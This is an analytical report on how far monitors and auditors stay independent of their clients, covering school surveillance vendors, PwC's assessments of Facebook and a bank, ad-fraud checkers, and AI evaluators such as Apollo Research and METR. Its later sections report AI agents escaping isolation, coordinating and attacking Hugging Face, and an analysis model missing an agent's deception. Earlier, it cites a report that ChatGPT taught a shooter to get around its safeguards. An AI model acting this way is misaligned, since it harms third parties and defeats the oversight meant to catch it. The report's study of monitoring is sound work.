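Vancouver Public Schools in Washington State agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, or roughly $5 per student a year. That is about the cost of one extra counselor. In a single year, Gaggle's alerts concerned nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of those enrolled. The principal's office called in one of them, a girl, over a short story with a mildly violent scene. The conversation took up her time and that of district staff. Gaggle's fee was fixed for the three years, so it did not depend on whether the story was a real threat.

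False alarms also expose students' private writing to more people. Gaggle saved a screenshot for each alert, and Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some of them about depression, eating disorders or sexuality. The alerts had potentially outed at least six students to school officials. Gaggle has since started requiring a login to open screenshots more than 72 hours old. It says newer ones open without a login because emergency contacts need quick access.

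Schools also often face the lawsuits. The Tennessee girl's parents sued the school system, and in Lawrence nine current and former students sued the district, not Gaggle, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*.

A vendor may count a false alarm as a success. In a press release, GoGuardian (2025) claimed that Beacon had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm". According to a footnote, this is the number of students its alerts had identified to schools as at risk, which could include a student who had written a gloomy poem. If GoGuardian's alerts were wrong as often as Gaggle's were in Lawrence, around 12,000 of these students would have been in no danger. GoGuardian's error rate may be different, but its count would be the same whatever the rate.

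Vendors have some reason to avoid false alarms. Those that employ reviewers pay for the time spent on each one, and annoyed clients can leave. Durham Public Schools in North Carolina dropped Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. In Pennsylvania, Hempfield Area High School switched off a weapons detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). Schools probably notice false weapons alarms more readily than needless talks with a counselor, because the alarms disrupt the day in front of everybody and the talks are private. Some staff also welcome these talks. One Vancouver counselor said that alerts let her meet students she didn't yet know.

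### How extra flags hide real ones

Suppose a school counselor can properly investigate 20 alerts a month. Her vendor sends 20, of which seven are real, and she reaches all seven students. The vendor then makes its software more sensitive and sends 60 alerts, of which eight are real. If she can't tell in advance which are real and picks 20 at random, she will reach fewer than three of the eight students on average. The monitor's recall has risen, but fewer students get help.

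After weeks of false alarms over song lyrics and history essays, she may also mistake a real note for another essay. GoGuardian acknowledges that too many alerts can cause "alert fatigue" and missed signals, though it said so while advertising a remedy. GoGuardian and Gaggle both sort alerts by urgency, which helps, but a real threat that the software ranks low will still wait behind false alarms ranked above it.

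Not every school is overloaded with alerts. A counselor in Vancouver said they received only three or four a month, and in about half of these cases the district contacted the parents immediately. Securly's flags on AI chats averaged about 18 per district over twelve weeks, though large districts presumably got many more. How many alerts are too many depends on who is there to respond. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 report from the research organization RAND on school monitoring, said that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counselors.

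Too many flags can also make students hide what the monitor is supposed to find. The Vancouver counselor said Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students found a workaround once they knew about it. In Owasso, Oklahoma, a girl stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. The Lawrence students allege that Gaggle has intercepted messages about mental health before they reached the teachers, counselors or parents they were meant for. If that is true, the software delayed requests for help that schools bought it to find.

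### Does school monitoring prevent harm?

RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and Bryan and Lurye reported in 2025 that no independent research had shown that monitoring measurably reduced suicide or violence. In one case in its favor, a student in the Seattle area who may have been a victim of trafficking deliberately used a Gaggle-monitored account to ask staff for help. Such cases show that monitoring sometimes works, but not how often, or whether a counselor hired with the same money would have helped more students.

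The most ambitious statistical study is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a 2025 preprint. It compares 65 counties that used Beacon over a sustained period with 1,236 control counties. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that tests whether a gap opens between two groups after one of them changes something. Suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The gap remained after adjustment for population and region.

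This is weak evidence that Beacon caused the difference. Nobody assigned the software at random, and a district that buys it may also be hiring counselors or training teachers. Counties that kept using it may have been better run than those that gave it up. County figures also include young people whom Beacon never monitored. The pandemic affected places differently, so groups with similar rates before it might have diverged even without Beacon.

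According to the study, "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian (2025) repeats that warning in its announcement, then adds that the findings "strongly suggest" that such tools may play a meaningful role. A footnote in the announcement begins "We analyzed", so the company may have taken part in the research. The company's later press release presents the result as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives" and omits the warning.

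GoGuardian also cites the Neosho district in Missouri, which had averaged two student suicides a year and then had none for four years after adopting Beacon. If two a year was Neosho's normal rate, the chance of four years without any would be about 1 in 3,000. But districts tend to buy such software after an unusually bad period, when the number would probably fall anyway. Neosho also started community programs to meet children's basic physical and emotional needs, and no one can separate their effect from Beacon's.

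RAND recommends that schools track false positives, police involvement, discipline and what happens to students after alerts, according to District Administration. Officials in Owasso, which received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in one school year, said they did not track how well the software worked but believed it had saved lives.

### When someone has to decide

A correct judgment about a flag helps only if it reaches the people who act on it. In October 2025, software from Omnilert that looks for guns in security camera footage raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland, where a student had been eating Doritos while he waited for a ride home. Omnilert's staff review such alerts before passing them to school security, and school officials then decide whether to involve the police. Someone had already canceled this alert, but officers still arrived with guns drawn, made four teenagers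 kneel, and handcuffed and searched them, according to the students' complaint. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the students have sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police. If their suit succeeds, Omnilert may bear more of the cost of a false alarm than most vendors do.

The opposite failure is to identify a possible danger and tell nobody who could stop it. The government of British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California over a deadly school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in the province, in February 2026. It alleges that OpenAI flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT before the shooting but did not warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

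On this account, the monitoring worked up to the point where someone had to decide what to do. OpenAI itself decided not to tell the police. Hiring a vendor to read the chats would not have changed that, because the vendor would have reported to OpenAI, which would still have made the decision. A better classifier would not have helped either, except perhaps by making the danger look more certain.

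The conversations may also have reflected badly on the product. An American journalist who obtained some of them reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). There is no evidence that this influenced OpenAI's decision. But a company in that position has to judge a threat using a record that could expose a fault in its own model, and no one outside sees the record unless the company or a court releases it.

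After the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized publicly, but the province alleges that the company never delivered the reforms it promised. OpenAI's current criteria for calling the police are flexible, but without a count of referrals from before the shooting, outsiders can't tell whether the company has become more willing to call them.

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging the order, as paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. Until someone outside the company can read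 those documents, it will be hard to tell whether the problem was OpenAI's rule or how its staff applied it.

The lawsuit and the publicity have probably made OpenAI more afraid of missing a case. If so, it will move toward the schools' position and accept more false alarms, some of which will end with police at an innocent person's home. Snapchat's software, for example, detected a teenage girl's joke about school shootings in a private story. The company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours, according to her lawyer.

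A contract can't remove this trade-off, but it can name the person at the client who decides on each kind of flag, set a deadline, and require a written reason whenever that person takes no action on a serious one. It should also specify what the vendor must do if nobody replies. Gaggle, for example, phones the school first and turns to the police only if no one answers. Such a rule would not have been enough in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the client had the information and decided against a referral. To cover that case, the contract would have to let the vendor take a serious flag to someone other than the manager who dismissed it.

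## How have paid assessors come to serve their clients?

A monitor that works for the same company for years can gradually come to put that company's interests ahead of its duty to report what it finds. This is called *client capture*. The monitor has a conflict of interest from the day it signs the contract, but an honest monitor can resist it. After capture, the monitor's staff may no longer notice the conflict.

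Assessors can begin to serve their clients for financial reasons. A vendor that depends on one large client could lose much of its income if the two quarrel. If it also sells that client other services, its managers may come to treat the monitoring as a way to win more of that work.

The client can also shape the monitor's work. If the client chooses which products the monitor examines and supplies all the evidence, the monitor may come to see the business as the client's managers do. If the client reviews drafts, it can correct real mistakes, but it can also ask for milder wording. People may also move between the two firms. A monitor's employee who hopes for a job with the client has a reason to be agreeable, and one who used to work there may regard its habits as normal, though they also know where to look for trouble.

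These pressures don't always lead assessors to favor their clients, and their effects may be reversible. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants that had no say in choosing or paying them. So a vendor's contract alone can't prove capture. When a favorable report turns out to be wrong, the vendor may have changed its findings to suit the client, but the assignment may also have been too narrow to include the problem, or the vendor's methods may have failed to detect it. Only changed findings are direct evidence of capture, because a regulator may have set the narrow assignment and an honest vendor can miss problems.

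### How PwC assessed Facebook

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, settled a privacy case against Facebook. Its *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a privacy program and to have a "qualified, objective, independent" professional assess it, first after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook selected the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and used the accounting firm PwC.

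The assessor had to list Facebook's privacy controls, the policies and procedures meant to protect users' data. It had to explain why they suited a company of Facebook's size and activities and how they met the order's requirements. It also had to certify that the controls had worked well enough throughout the reporting period to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting privacy. The order did not require the assessor to look for weaknesses. Facebook could keep every report after the first in its own files unless the FTC asked for it.

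FTC officials expected a serious audit. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) recounts that Jim Kohm, of the FTC's enforcement division, predicted that one might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Facebook and Google, which were under similar FTC orders, both chose an *attestation*. In an attestation, a company's managers choose the criteria and make statements about their own business, and an accountant reports on whether the evidence supports those statements.

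Gray, then a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, argues that such an assessment can be circular. Managers assert that they have a reasonable privacy program, and the assessor certifies the program based on that assertion. The FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems that a company overlooked or failed to disclose properly, which managers are unlikely to mention to an assessor. In Gray's example, one assessor might check that a company has a policy against weak passwords, while a more thorough one would try to set up access with a weak password.

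Gray found that the assessments used customized checklists, even though the accounting profession already had a detailed list of privacy principles that PwC could have used. Google's assessment covered a period in which the FTC was pursuing the company over its tracking of Safari users, yet the public version did not mention the case. Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, so the assessors may have done more than the public pages show. But a favorable assessment is useful to the company even if it is not thorough. In another case, an FTC commissioner argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security after an outside assessor had approved it.

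### What PwC left out, and what Facebook knew

The FTC asked for PwC to verify in detail how far its latest assessment of Facebook's privacy program covered the companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC (Facebook, 2015). PwC said it had left out businesses that still operated independently, except where they used Facebook's controls, because the FTC's order called for a privacy program at Facebook itself.

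PwC may have read the order correctly. Its use of "client" was ordinary, and it offered to speak to the FTC's staff directly. But the arrangement gave Facebook a part in every exchange between the FTC and PwC. In 2017 the FTC asked about acquisitions again, and PwC again addressed its reply to Facebook. The reply briefly endorsed Facebook's answer instead of giving the independent account the FTC wanted. PwC said that it had read the answer, that the answer matched the controls described in the assessment, and that it had tested those controls.

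PwC's assessment of the two years to February 11, 2017, completed that April, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Yet by December 2015, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2019), Facebook knew that a researcher had improperly sold information about tens of millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The commission, which polices what companies tell investors, accused Facebook of describing such misuse as merely hypothetical until mid-March 2018.

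So Facebook knew about the sale about 16 months before PwC finished the report. PwC relied on managers' statements, so it had little chance of finding out unless Facebook told it. If Facebook did, PwC's favorable conclusion is much harder to defend. The 2012 order did not specifically require Facebook to tell its assessor when someone misused users' data.

PwC's next assessment, covering 2017 to 2019, found by contrast that Facebook had not properly authorized the developers who built products on its platform and had no adequate procedure for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders. PwC could not complete the work, but wrote that it would otherwise have concluded that the controls were not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

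This shows that PwC could give Facebook bad news. But it is hard to give the firm much credit, because by then the scandal was public, Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg, and the FTC had reopened its investigation. PwC probably looked harder this time, though Facebook's controls may instead have worsened after 2017. The Cambridge Analytica sale had already exposed problems with developers and incident handling during the earlier period. A favorable report had also become far riskier for PwC.

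The FTC seems to have partly blamed the assessor. Its chairman, Joe Simons, told a senator in October 2019 that the agency had "effectively removed" assessors "in this case and others" by declining to re-approve those who had been "insufficiently rigorous" (Communications Daily, *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor*, 2019). He criticized weak work but did not accuse PwC of changing a finding, so the Facebook case is evidence of narrow scope and poor testing. Capture could help explain why PwC accepted both, but so could the wording of the order and accountants' ordinary habits.

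### The FTC's new terms

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) changed the assessor's job in ways that closely match what had gone wrong:

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Certify that the controls worked | Judge whether the program worked and identify gaps or weaknesses |
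| Evidence | Procedures generally accepted in the profession | Specific evidence, with an explanation of why it is sufficient; no finding may rely primarily on managers' assertions |
| Who gets the report | The FTC gets the first, and later ones if it asks | The FTC gets every report within ten days |
| Known misuse of data | No specific duty to tell the assessor | Facebook must tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that outsiders misused the data of 500 or more users |
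| Choice of assessor | Facebook selects, and the FTC must approve | The same, but independent directors must also approve, and Facebook needs their majority vote to remove an assessor |

The assessor must also meet those independent directors every quarter, partly without Facebook's managers present. It must keep its documents for five years and give them to the FTC on request, and cannot refuse on grounds of confidentiality. The order also extends the privacy program and the assessments to WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014.

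Of these changes, the 30-day rule would probably have mattered most in the Cambridge Analytica affair. If Facebook had confirmed the sale in December 2015 and obeyed such a rule, PwC and the FTC would have known by the end of January 2016, more than two years before the public did. The rule still depends on Facebook to investigate and report honestly, though concealing an incident would now break a specific duty.

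Facebook still selects the assessor under the 2019 order, so one way for the company to capture the assessor remains. Gray had proposed that assessors report directly to the FTC. The order comes closer to this than the old one did, but Facebook is still the assessor's client.

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new terms. MLex reported that Protiviti found gaps and weaknesses, and judged that Facebook had laid the foundations for improvement but had moved too slowly in several areas. Protiviti said it had not relied on managers' assertions. It may have been candid partly because the order required the assessor to look for gaps. The public could not see all of Protiviti's recommendations, because Facebook and the FTC redacted parts of the report.

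### How PwC changed a report about a bank

PwC's work for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, Japan's biggest lender, provides direct evidence of altered findings. According to Business Insurance's *PwC settles with New York regulator over work with Bank of Tokyo*, the bank had removed details from wire transfers worth $100 billion, which deprived the authorities of a way to spot dealings with Iran and other countries under American sanctions. This practice is called wire stripping. Banks check the names in incoming payments against a list, so a payment without the revealing names can pass. The bank began an investigation in 2007 and submitted PwC's report on the transfers to regulators.

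PwC removed a warning about a bank's scheme to delete information from wire transfers after the bank's executives pressed it to do so. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, announced this finding in August 2014 (The Jordan Times, *New York state fines Pricewaterhouse Coopers, suspends consulting*, 2014). According to WealthBriefing, PwC replaced a passage about the bank's instructions for deleting the information with what the regulator called a "nondescript reference". The instructions suggested that the bank had told its staff to make the deletions as a regular practice. Without that passage, regulators could more easily have mistaken the missing information for a series of clerical errors.

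Clients often ask for changes to a draft, and many of those requests are proper. If PwC had misread a date or confused two accounts, the bank should have said so. In this case, the regulator found that the change hid something important from the people the bank had obtained the report for.

The regulator also found signs of a broader problem within PwC's team. According to WealthBriefing, it said that a director who worked on the report had repeatedly "elevated his apparent concern for client satisfaction over the need for objective inquiry" in emails to colleagues. No one at PwC reprimanded him or told him the comments were inappropriate. This fits the definition of capture better than a single bad decision would, because it suggests that his colleagues saw nothing unusual in what he wrote.

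PwC paid $25 million, and its regulatory advisory unit accepted a two-year suspension from certain consulting work for banks that New York regulates. The Associated Press, in The Washington Times (2014), reported that the suspension applied to new bank clients. Gandel (2014) pointed out in *PwC fined for protecting bank that it monitored* that PwC would still do plenty of work helping banks comply with regulators. Miles Everson of PwC replied that the matter related to a single engagement. His point is fair, since one report can't show how often a firm of PwC's size gives in to a client.

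In November 2014 the bank agreed to pay a further $315 million for pressuring PwC, according to DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014). This was more than 12 times PwC's payment and more than the $250 million the bank had paid in 2013 over the transfers themselves. A penalty that large gives clients a strong reason not to ask for such changes, which may protect a report better than expecting every vendor to refuse. But the penalty came seven years after the bank's investigation began, and only because a regulator had received the report and later looked into how PwC had written it.

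### How bots got past the advertising checkers

Companies that advertise online want people to see their ads, but some visitors to any website are bots. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) sell advertisers tools to deal with bots. The tools also check whether an ad was viewable and whether it appeared beside material that could embarrass the brand.

Advertisers buy much of their space through automated auctions that take place as a web page loads. A *pre-bid* tool flags visitors who look like bots before the advertiser's software bids, so that the software can skip them. After the ad has run, detection software checks whether people or bots received it and can remove the bots from the count. The industry uses "general invalid traffic" for bots that a routine check can identify, such as those on a published list, and "sophisticated invalid traffic" for bots designed to pass for human.

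On March 28, 2025, the research firm Adalytics published a report on ads that had gone to bots. The ads came from thousands of brands, many of which had paid extra for services that promised to detect and stop bots, according to Campaign Asia. US Navy ads had gone to bots that ran on Google's cloud servers and openly identified themselves as bots, and the ads' code contained a label that seemed to refer to a charge for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance. Adalytics reported that the problem had lasted at least five years and that many of the affected ads appeared to use tools from DoubleVerify or IAS.

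Many of these bots should have been easy to catch because they appeared on standard industry lists of known bots and data center addresses, as AdExchanger's *Adalytics* explained. An advertiser also gave AdExchanger log files of recent ads that had gone to bots from HTTP Archive, a project that records how websites are built, so the evidence did not come from Adalytics alone. AdExchanger reported that the logs included the marker by which those bots identify themselves. A pre-bid tool can use such a marker only if it receives it in time, and AdExchanger discussed missing data of this kind as one possible explanation for the failure to catch the bots.

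Adalytics has a commercial interest in the dispute because it helps brands analyze where their ads appear, and an advertiser that loses faith in DoubleVerify is a possible customer. DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics’ GIVT Report* (2025), issued the same day, accuses Adalytics of manipulating data and using its reports as marketing. DoubleVerify has at least as much at stake, because Adalytics' report questions a product it sells.

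DoubleVerify's main defense is that Adalytics confused two services, blocking before a bid and detection. An ad that reaches a known bot, it argues, can still be removed from the count later. DoubleVerify's *Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report* therefore disputes the suggestion that advertisers were billed for ads served to declared bots. If this is right, an advertiser could have had thousands of ads go to bots and paid for none of them. Neither a record of an ad reaching a bot nor a label in the ad's code can show whether the advertiser paid. To find out, an outsider would have to compare the ads in Adalytics' report with the final invoices.

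But the defense doesn't fully answer the complaint. An advertiser that pays extra to avoid bots presumably wants to avoid even those that would have been removed from its bill anyway. It also needs to know how many bots get through, which a collection of examples can't show, however long it is. Without the total number of bots that tried to view the ads, no one can calculate what share of them the tools caught.

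DoubleVerify also relied on accreditation. According to Campaign Asia, it said that it follows the standards of two industry bodies, the Media Rating Council and the Trustworthy Accountability Group, by filtering general invalid traffic after the bid and sophisticated invalid traffic before it. If that description is right, a firm can meet the standards while its clients' ads still go to bots on a public list, as long as it removes those ads from the count. Meeting the standards would then support a claim about billing, but would not show how well a pre-bid tool keeps ordinary bots away. DoubleVerify objects that Adalytics has no industry certification, which is a reason to check Adalytics's methods but does not make the advertiser's log files wrong.

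None of this is evidence that DoubleVerify or IAS changed a finding to please a client. Their advertising clients would normally want to hear about bots, so ordinary client capture is an unlikely explanation. A technical failure or a misunderstanding about what the service covered seems more likely. A firm that sells both the filter and the count of what got past it still has a conflict of interest, because a high count makes the filter look bad. DoubleVerify also lists products for publishers, which sell the advertising space and have less reason to welcome news that their visitors are bots.

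### What an AI monitoring contract could borrow

The Facebook case suggests looking first at what the monitor was allowed to examine. Suppose an AI company runs a chatbot and a coding agent, and pays a vendor to review only English chats that the company's own software has flagged. The vendor could truthfully report that it found no serious failures while the agent was deleting customers' files. The vendor's report should therefore state which products and languages the review left out, who made that choice, and how much of the company's traffic the vendor could see.

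A version of the 30-day rule would also help. An AI company often learns about harm from sources other than its monitor, such as the police or a user's family. If the company had to report each serious case to the vendor, the vendor could check whether it had read the person's chats and missed the danger. The company's lawyers may resist, because the result could become evidence against the company, and the search would expose more private conversations to the vendor's staff. Still, a vendor has few other ways to learn which cases it missed.

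Changes to drafts need a written record. A vendor might write, "The model gave 14 users advice on finding a person they had threatened", and after meeting with the client change it to "Some responses did not fully reflect company policy." Both sentences may be true, but only the first would alarm a director or a regulator. The contract could let the client correct facts in writing and require the vendor to keep every draft and give the final reader a list of the changes the client requested. Some staff would respond by putting less in writing, but a client would still find it harder to ask for the milder sentence if its own board was going to see the request.

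This protection works only if someone other than the manager who commissioned the report reads it. New York could act against PwC and the bank because the report had gone to regulators. When an AI company buys monitoring for its own use, there may be no other reader. The company could address this by having the vendor meet independent directors without managers present, as Facebook's assessor now must.

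The advertising dispute matters most for firms that monitor AI agents. An advertiser can get a refund for an ad shown to a bot, but a business cannot undo a leak of customer records by finding it in the next day's logs. A vendor should therefore publish separate figures for the harmful actions it stops in time and those it only reports afterwards. If it combines them into one detection rate, the buyer may think it has paid for prevention when much of what it gets is reports of harm already done.

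## How independent are the firms that monitor and test AI companies today?

*Evaluators* see more of AI companies' systems than any other outsiders. They test a model or its safeguards at particular times, while monitoring vendors watch continuously. Some organizations now do both. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to let a few evaluators work inside their offices, which the industry calls embedding.

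On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged every leading AI company to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own staff. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under its conditions, no AI company could own or govern an evaluator, and evaluators could not do other significant business with AI companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators would also be protected from retaliation, including through funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Many signatories work for evaluators and would benefit if AI companies had to give them access. But the conditions would also limit what evaluators can earn, and they are a useful standard for judging today's arrangements.

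### Apollo Research's several jobs

Apollo Research works both with AI companies and for businesses that use their products. It tests leading companies' models before release, mainly for deceptive behavior, and does joint research with OpenAI. Apollo's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced Watcher in February 2026, along with a partnership with the software company Tailscale. Watcher monitors coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Apollo's *AI Agent Monitoring*. Apollo has also run separate pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI to test the systems each built to monitor its own agents.

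Apollo Research learns how models misbehave by testing them, which helps it decide what its monitoring product, Watcher, should look for. Through Watcher, it also sees how agents behave in real businesses, which an artificial test may not reproduce. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team with a research group and a product group that "feed into each other".

The same links create conflicts of interest. Apollo has some reason to overstate the dangers of coding agents, because a frightening evaluation is good advertising for its product that controls them. It also has a reason to understate the dangers, because it needs AI companies to keep giving it access. Suppose Watcher's records showed that one company's agents deleted customers' files far more often than a rival's. Businesses choosing an agent would want to know, but publishing the comparison might anger a company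 whose next model Apollo hopes to test. Apollo says it intends to publish risk reports from large deployments, and readers will be able to see whether those reports name products.

In the pilots, Apollo Research tested monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI that do some of the same work as its own product, Watcher, so a customer might use them instead. Apollo could gain by finding them weak and by learning how they work. But it publishes its findings partly to help AI companies improve their monitors, and after the OpenAI pilot in September 2026 it was helping OpenAI fix the problems it had found. Apollo now plans to assess monitors mainly through embedded evaluations, where its staff would see even more of a competitor's system.

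Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out rules for handling such conflicts. Apollo generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. Underpaid inspectors can be careless, as with the auditors in Gujarat, which is a reason to charge full price even though it may look worse than working for free.

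Apollo wrote those rules while it still belonged to a nonprofit sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission as well as shareholders. It named ten investors, led by the investment firm 50Y, and none is a leading AI company (Apollo Research, 2026). Philanthropy still pays for part of its research and its policy work. Apollo also reserved a board seat for a "mission director", independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote this one.

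The published rules do not limit how much of Apollo's income may come from one AI company. They also do not cover shares that Apollo's investors may hold in the companies it tests, or whether a company under evaluation may buy Watcher. A large Watcher contract with such a company would breach the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business. In January Apollo promised a "separate product arm", but the product group shares its work with researchers, so it is not very separate. Apollo restricts sensitive information to as few people as practical, which should help if its staff apply the rule between the two groups.

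A dispute in late 2026 suggests that Apollo Research is willing to criticize a company it depends on. In November, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing and use within the company. Less than three weeks later, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. The limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

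Outsiders cannot settle the argument without seeing the agreement. Apollo's announcement had mentioned "scoped rules of access", but OpenAI had agreed beforehand that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that term, Apollo might have had to either stay silent or breach its contract.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR, which also tests AI models, is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who profit from a friendly report. Its conflict of interest comes from its need for access and resources. The best-documented example is its inquiry into an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

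After OpenAI's agents attacked another company, OpenAI invited the investigators and negotiated what they would investigate. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking tasks and had meant to isolate them, but many found a way to communicate and then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR called for independent investigations of such incidents, and OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on one, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. The two agreed on terms on July 29.

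METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared four weeks later. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to work with more data and answer questions their earlier drafts had raised. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack.

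| | What METR got | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, six of them close to questions METR had already proposed | OpenAI set the dates and added the seventh question |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and the main message board | METR could request data but not search OpenAI's systems |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, for analyzing the records | No access to the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
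| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | They were busy with OpenAI's own investigation |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms in general | OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information |

The agreed scope left out some of the most awkward questions for OpenAI. METR did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Nor did it cover similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The scope was narrow, like that of PwC's work for Facebook, but METR listed the omissions prominently in its public report. METR also had no chance to check OpenAI's separate account of the incident before publication. OpenAI wrote that METR's work had informed its analysis, but that does not mean METR endorsed everything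 in it.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, so they had to let AI agents do most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65 working years to read them all.

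*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) described the credits OpenAI gave METR as OpenAI paying for an inquiry into its own agents. That is fair, though METR could not have used credits to pay salaries or rent. The larger problem is that OpenAI controlled how much analysis METR could do. It raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. OpenAI was generous in this case, but an investigator who needs such help has a reason not to annoy the company that can provide it. METR might have bought computing elsewhere, but OpenAI would probably have objected to METR sending confidential OpenAI transcripts to a competitor's model.

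The credits also determined which model did the analysis. METR examined the records with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on. METR found that the model often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR spotted no deliberate lies in the analysis but could not rule them out, and it expected that other errors remained. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the researchers' warning that this dependence on the model could weaken the investigation. Tests of the monitor itself would need to examine whether related models tend to miss the same things.

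METR also disclosed how OpenAI had affected the text. The private version for OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. After OpenAI's comments, METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. It had worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting investigators again, and this influenced its judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. The footnote is unusually frank about the pressures that can lead to client capture. But readers still have to trust METR that the changes were harmless, because they can't see the drafts or a list of what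 OpenAI asked for.

Social ties add to the concern. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. METR also works in a research center that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges concludes that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. The last point seems the strongest, because disclosure lets readers take social ties into account but does not help an evaluator keep its access.

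### When an AI company buys the supplier

An AI company can also end a supplier's independence by buying all or part of it. Scale AI prepares training data for AI companies. It is not a monitoring vendor, but it handles similarly sensitive material, including clients' confidential data and unfinished products. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale for $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

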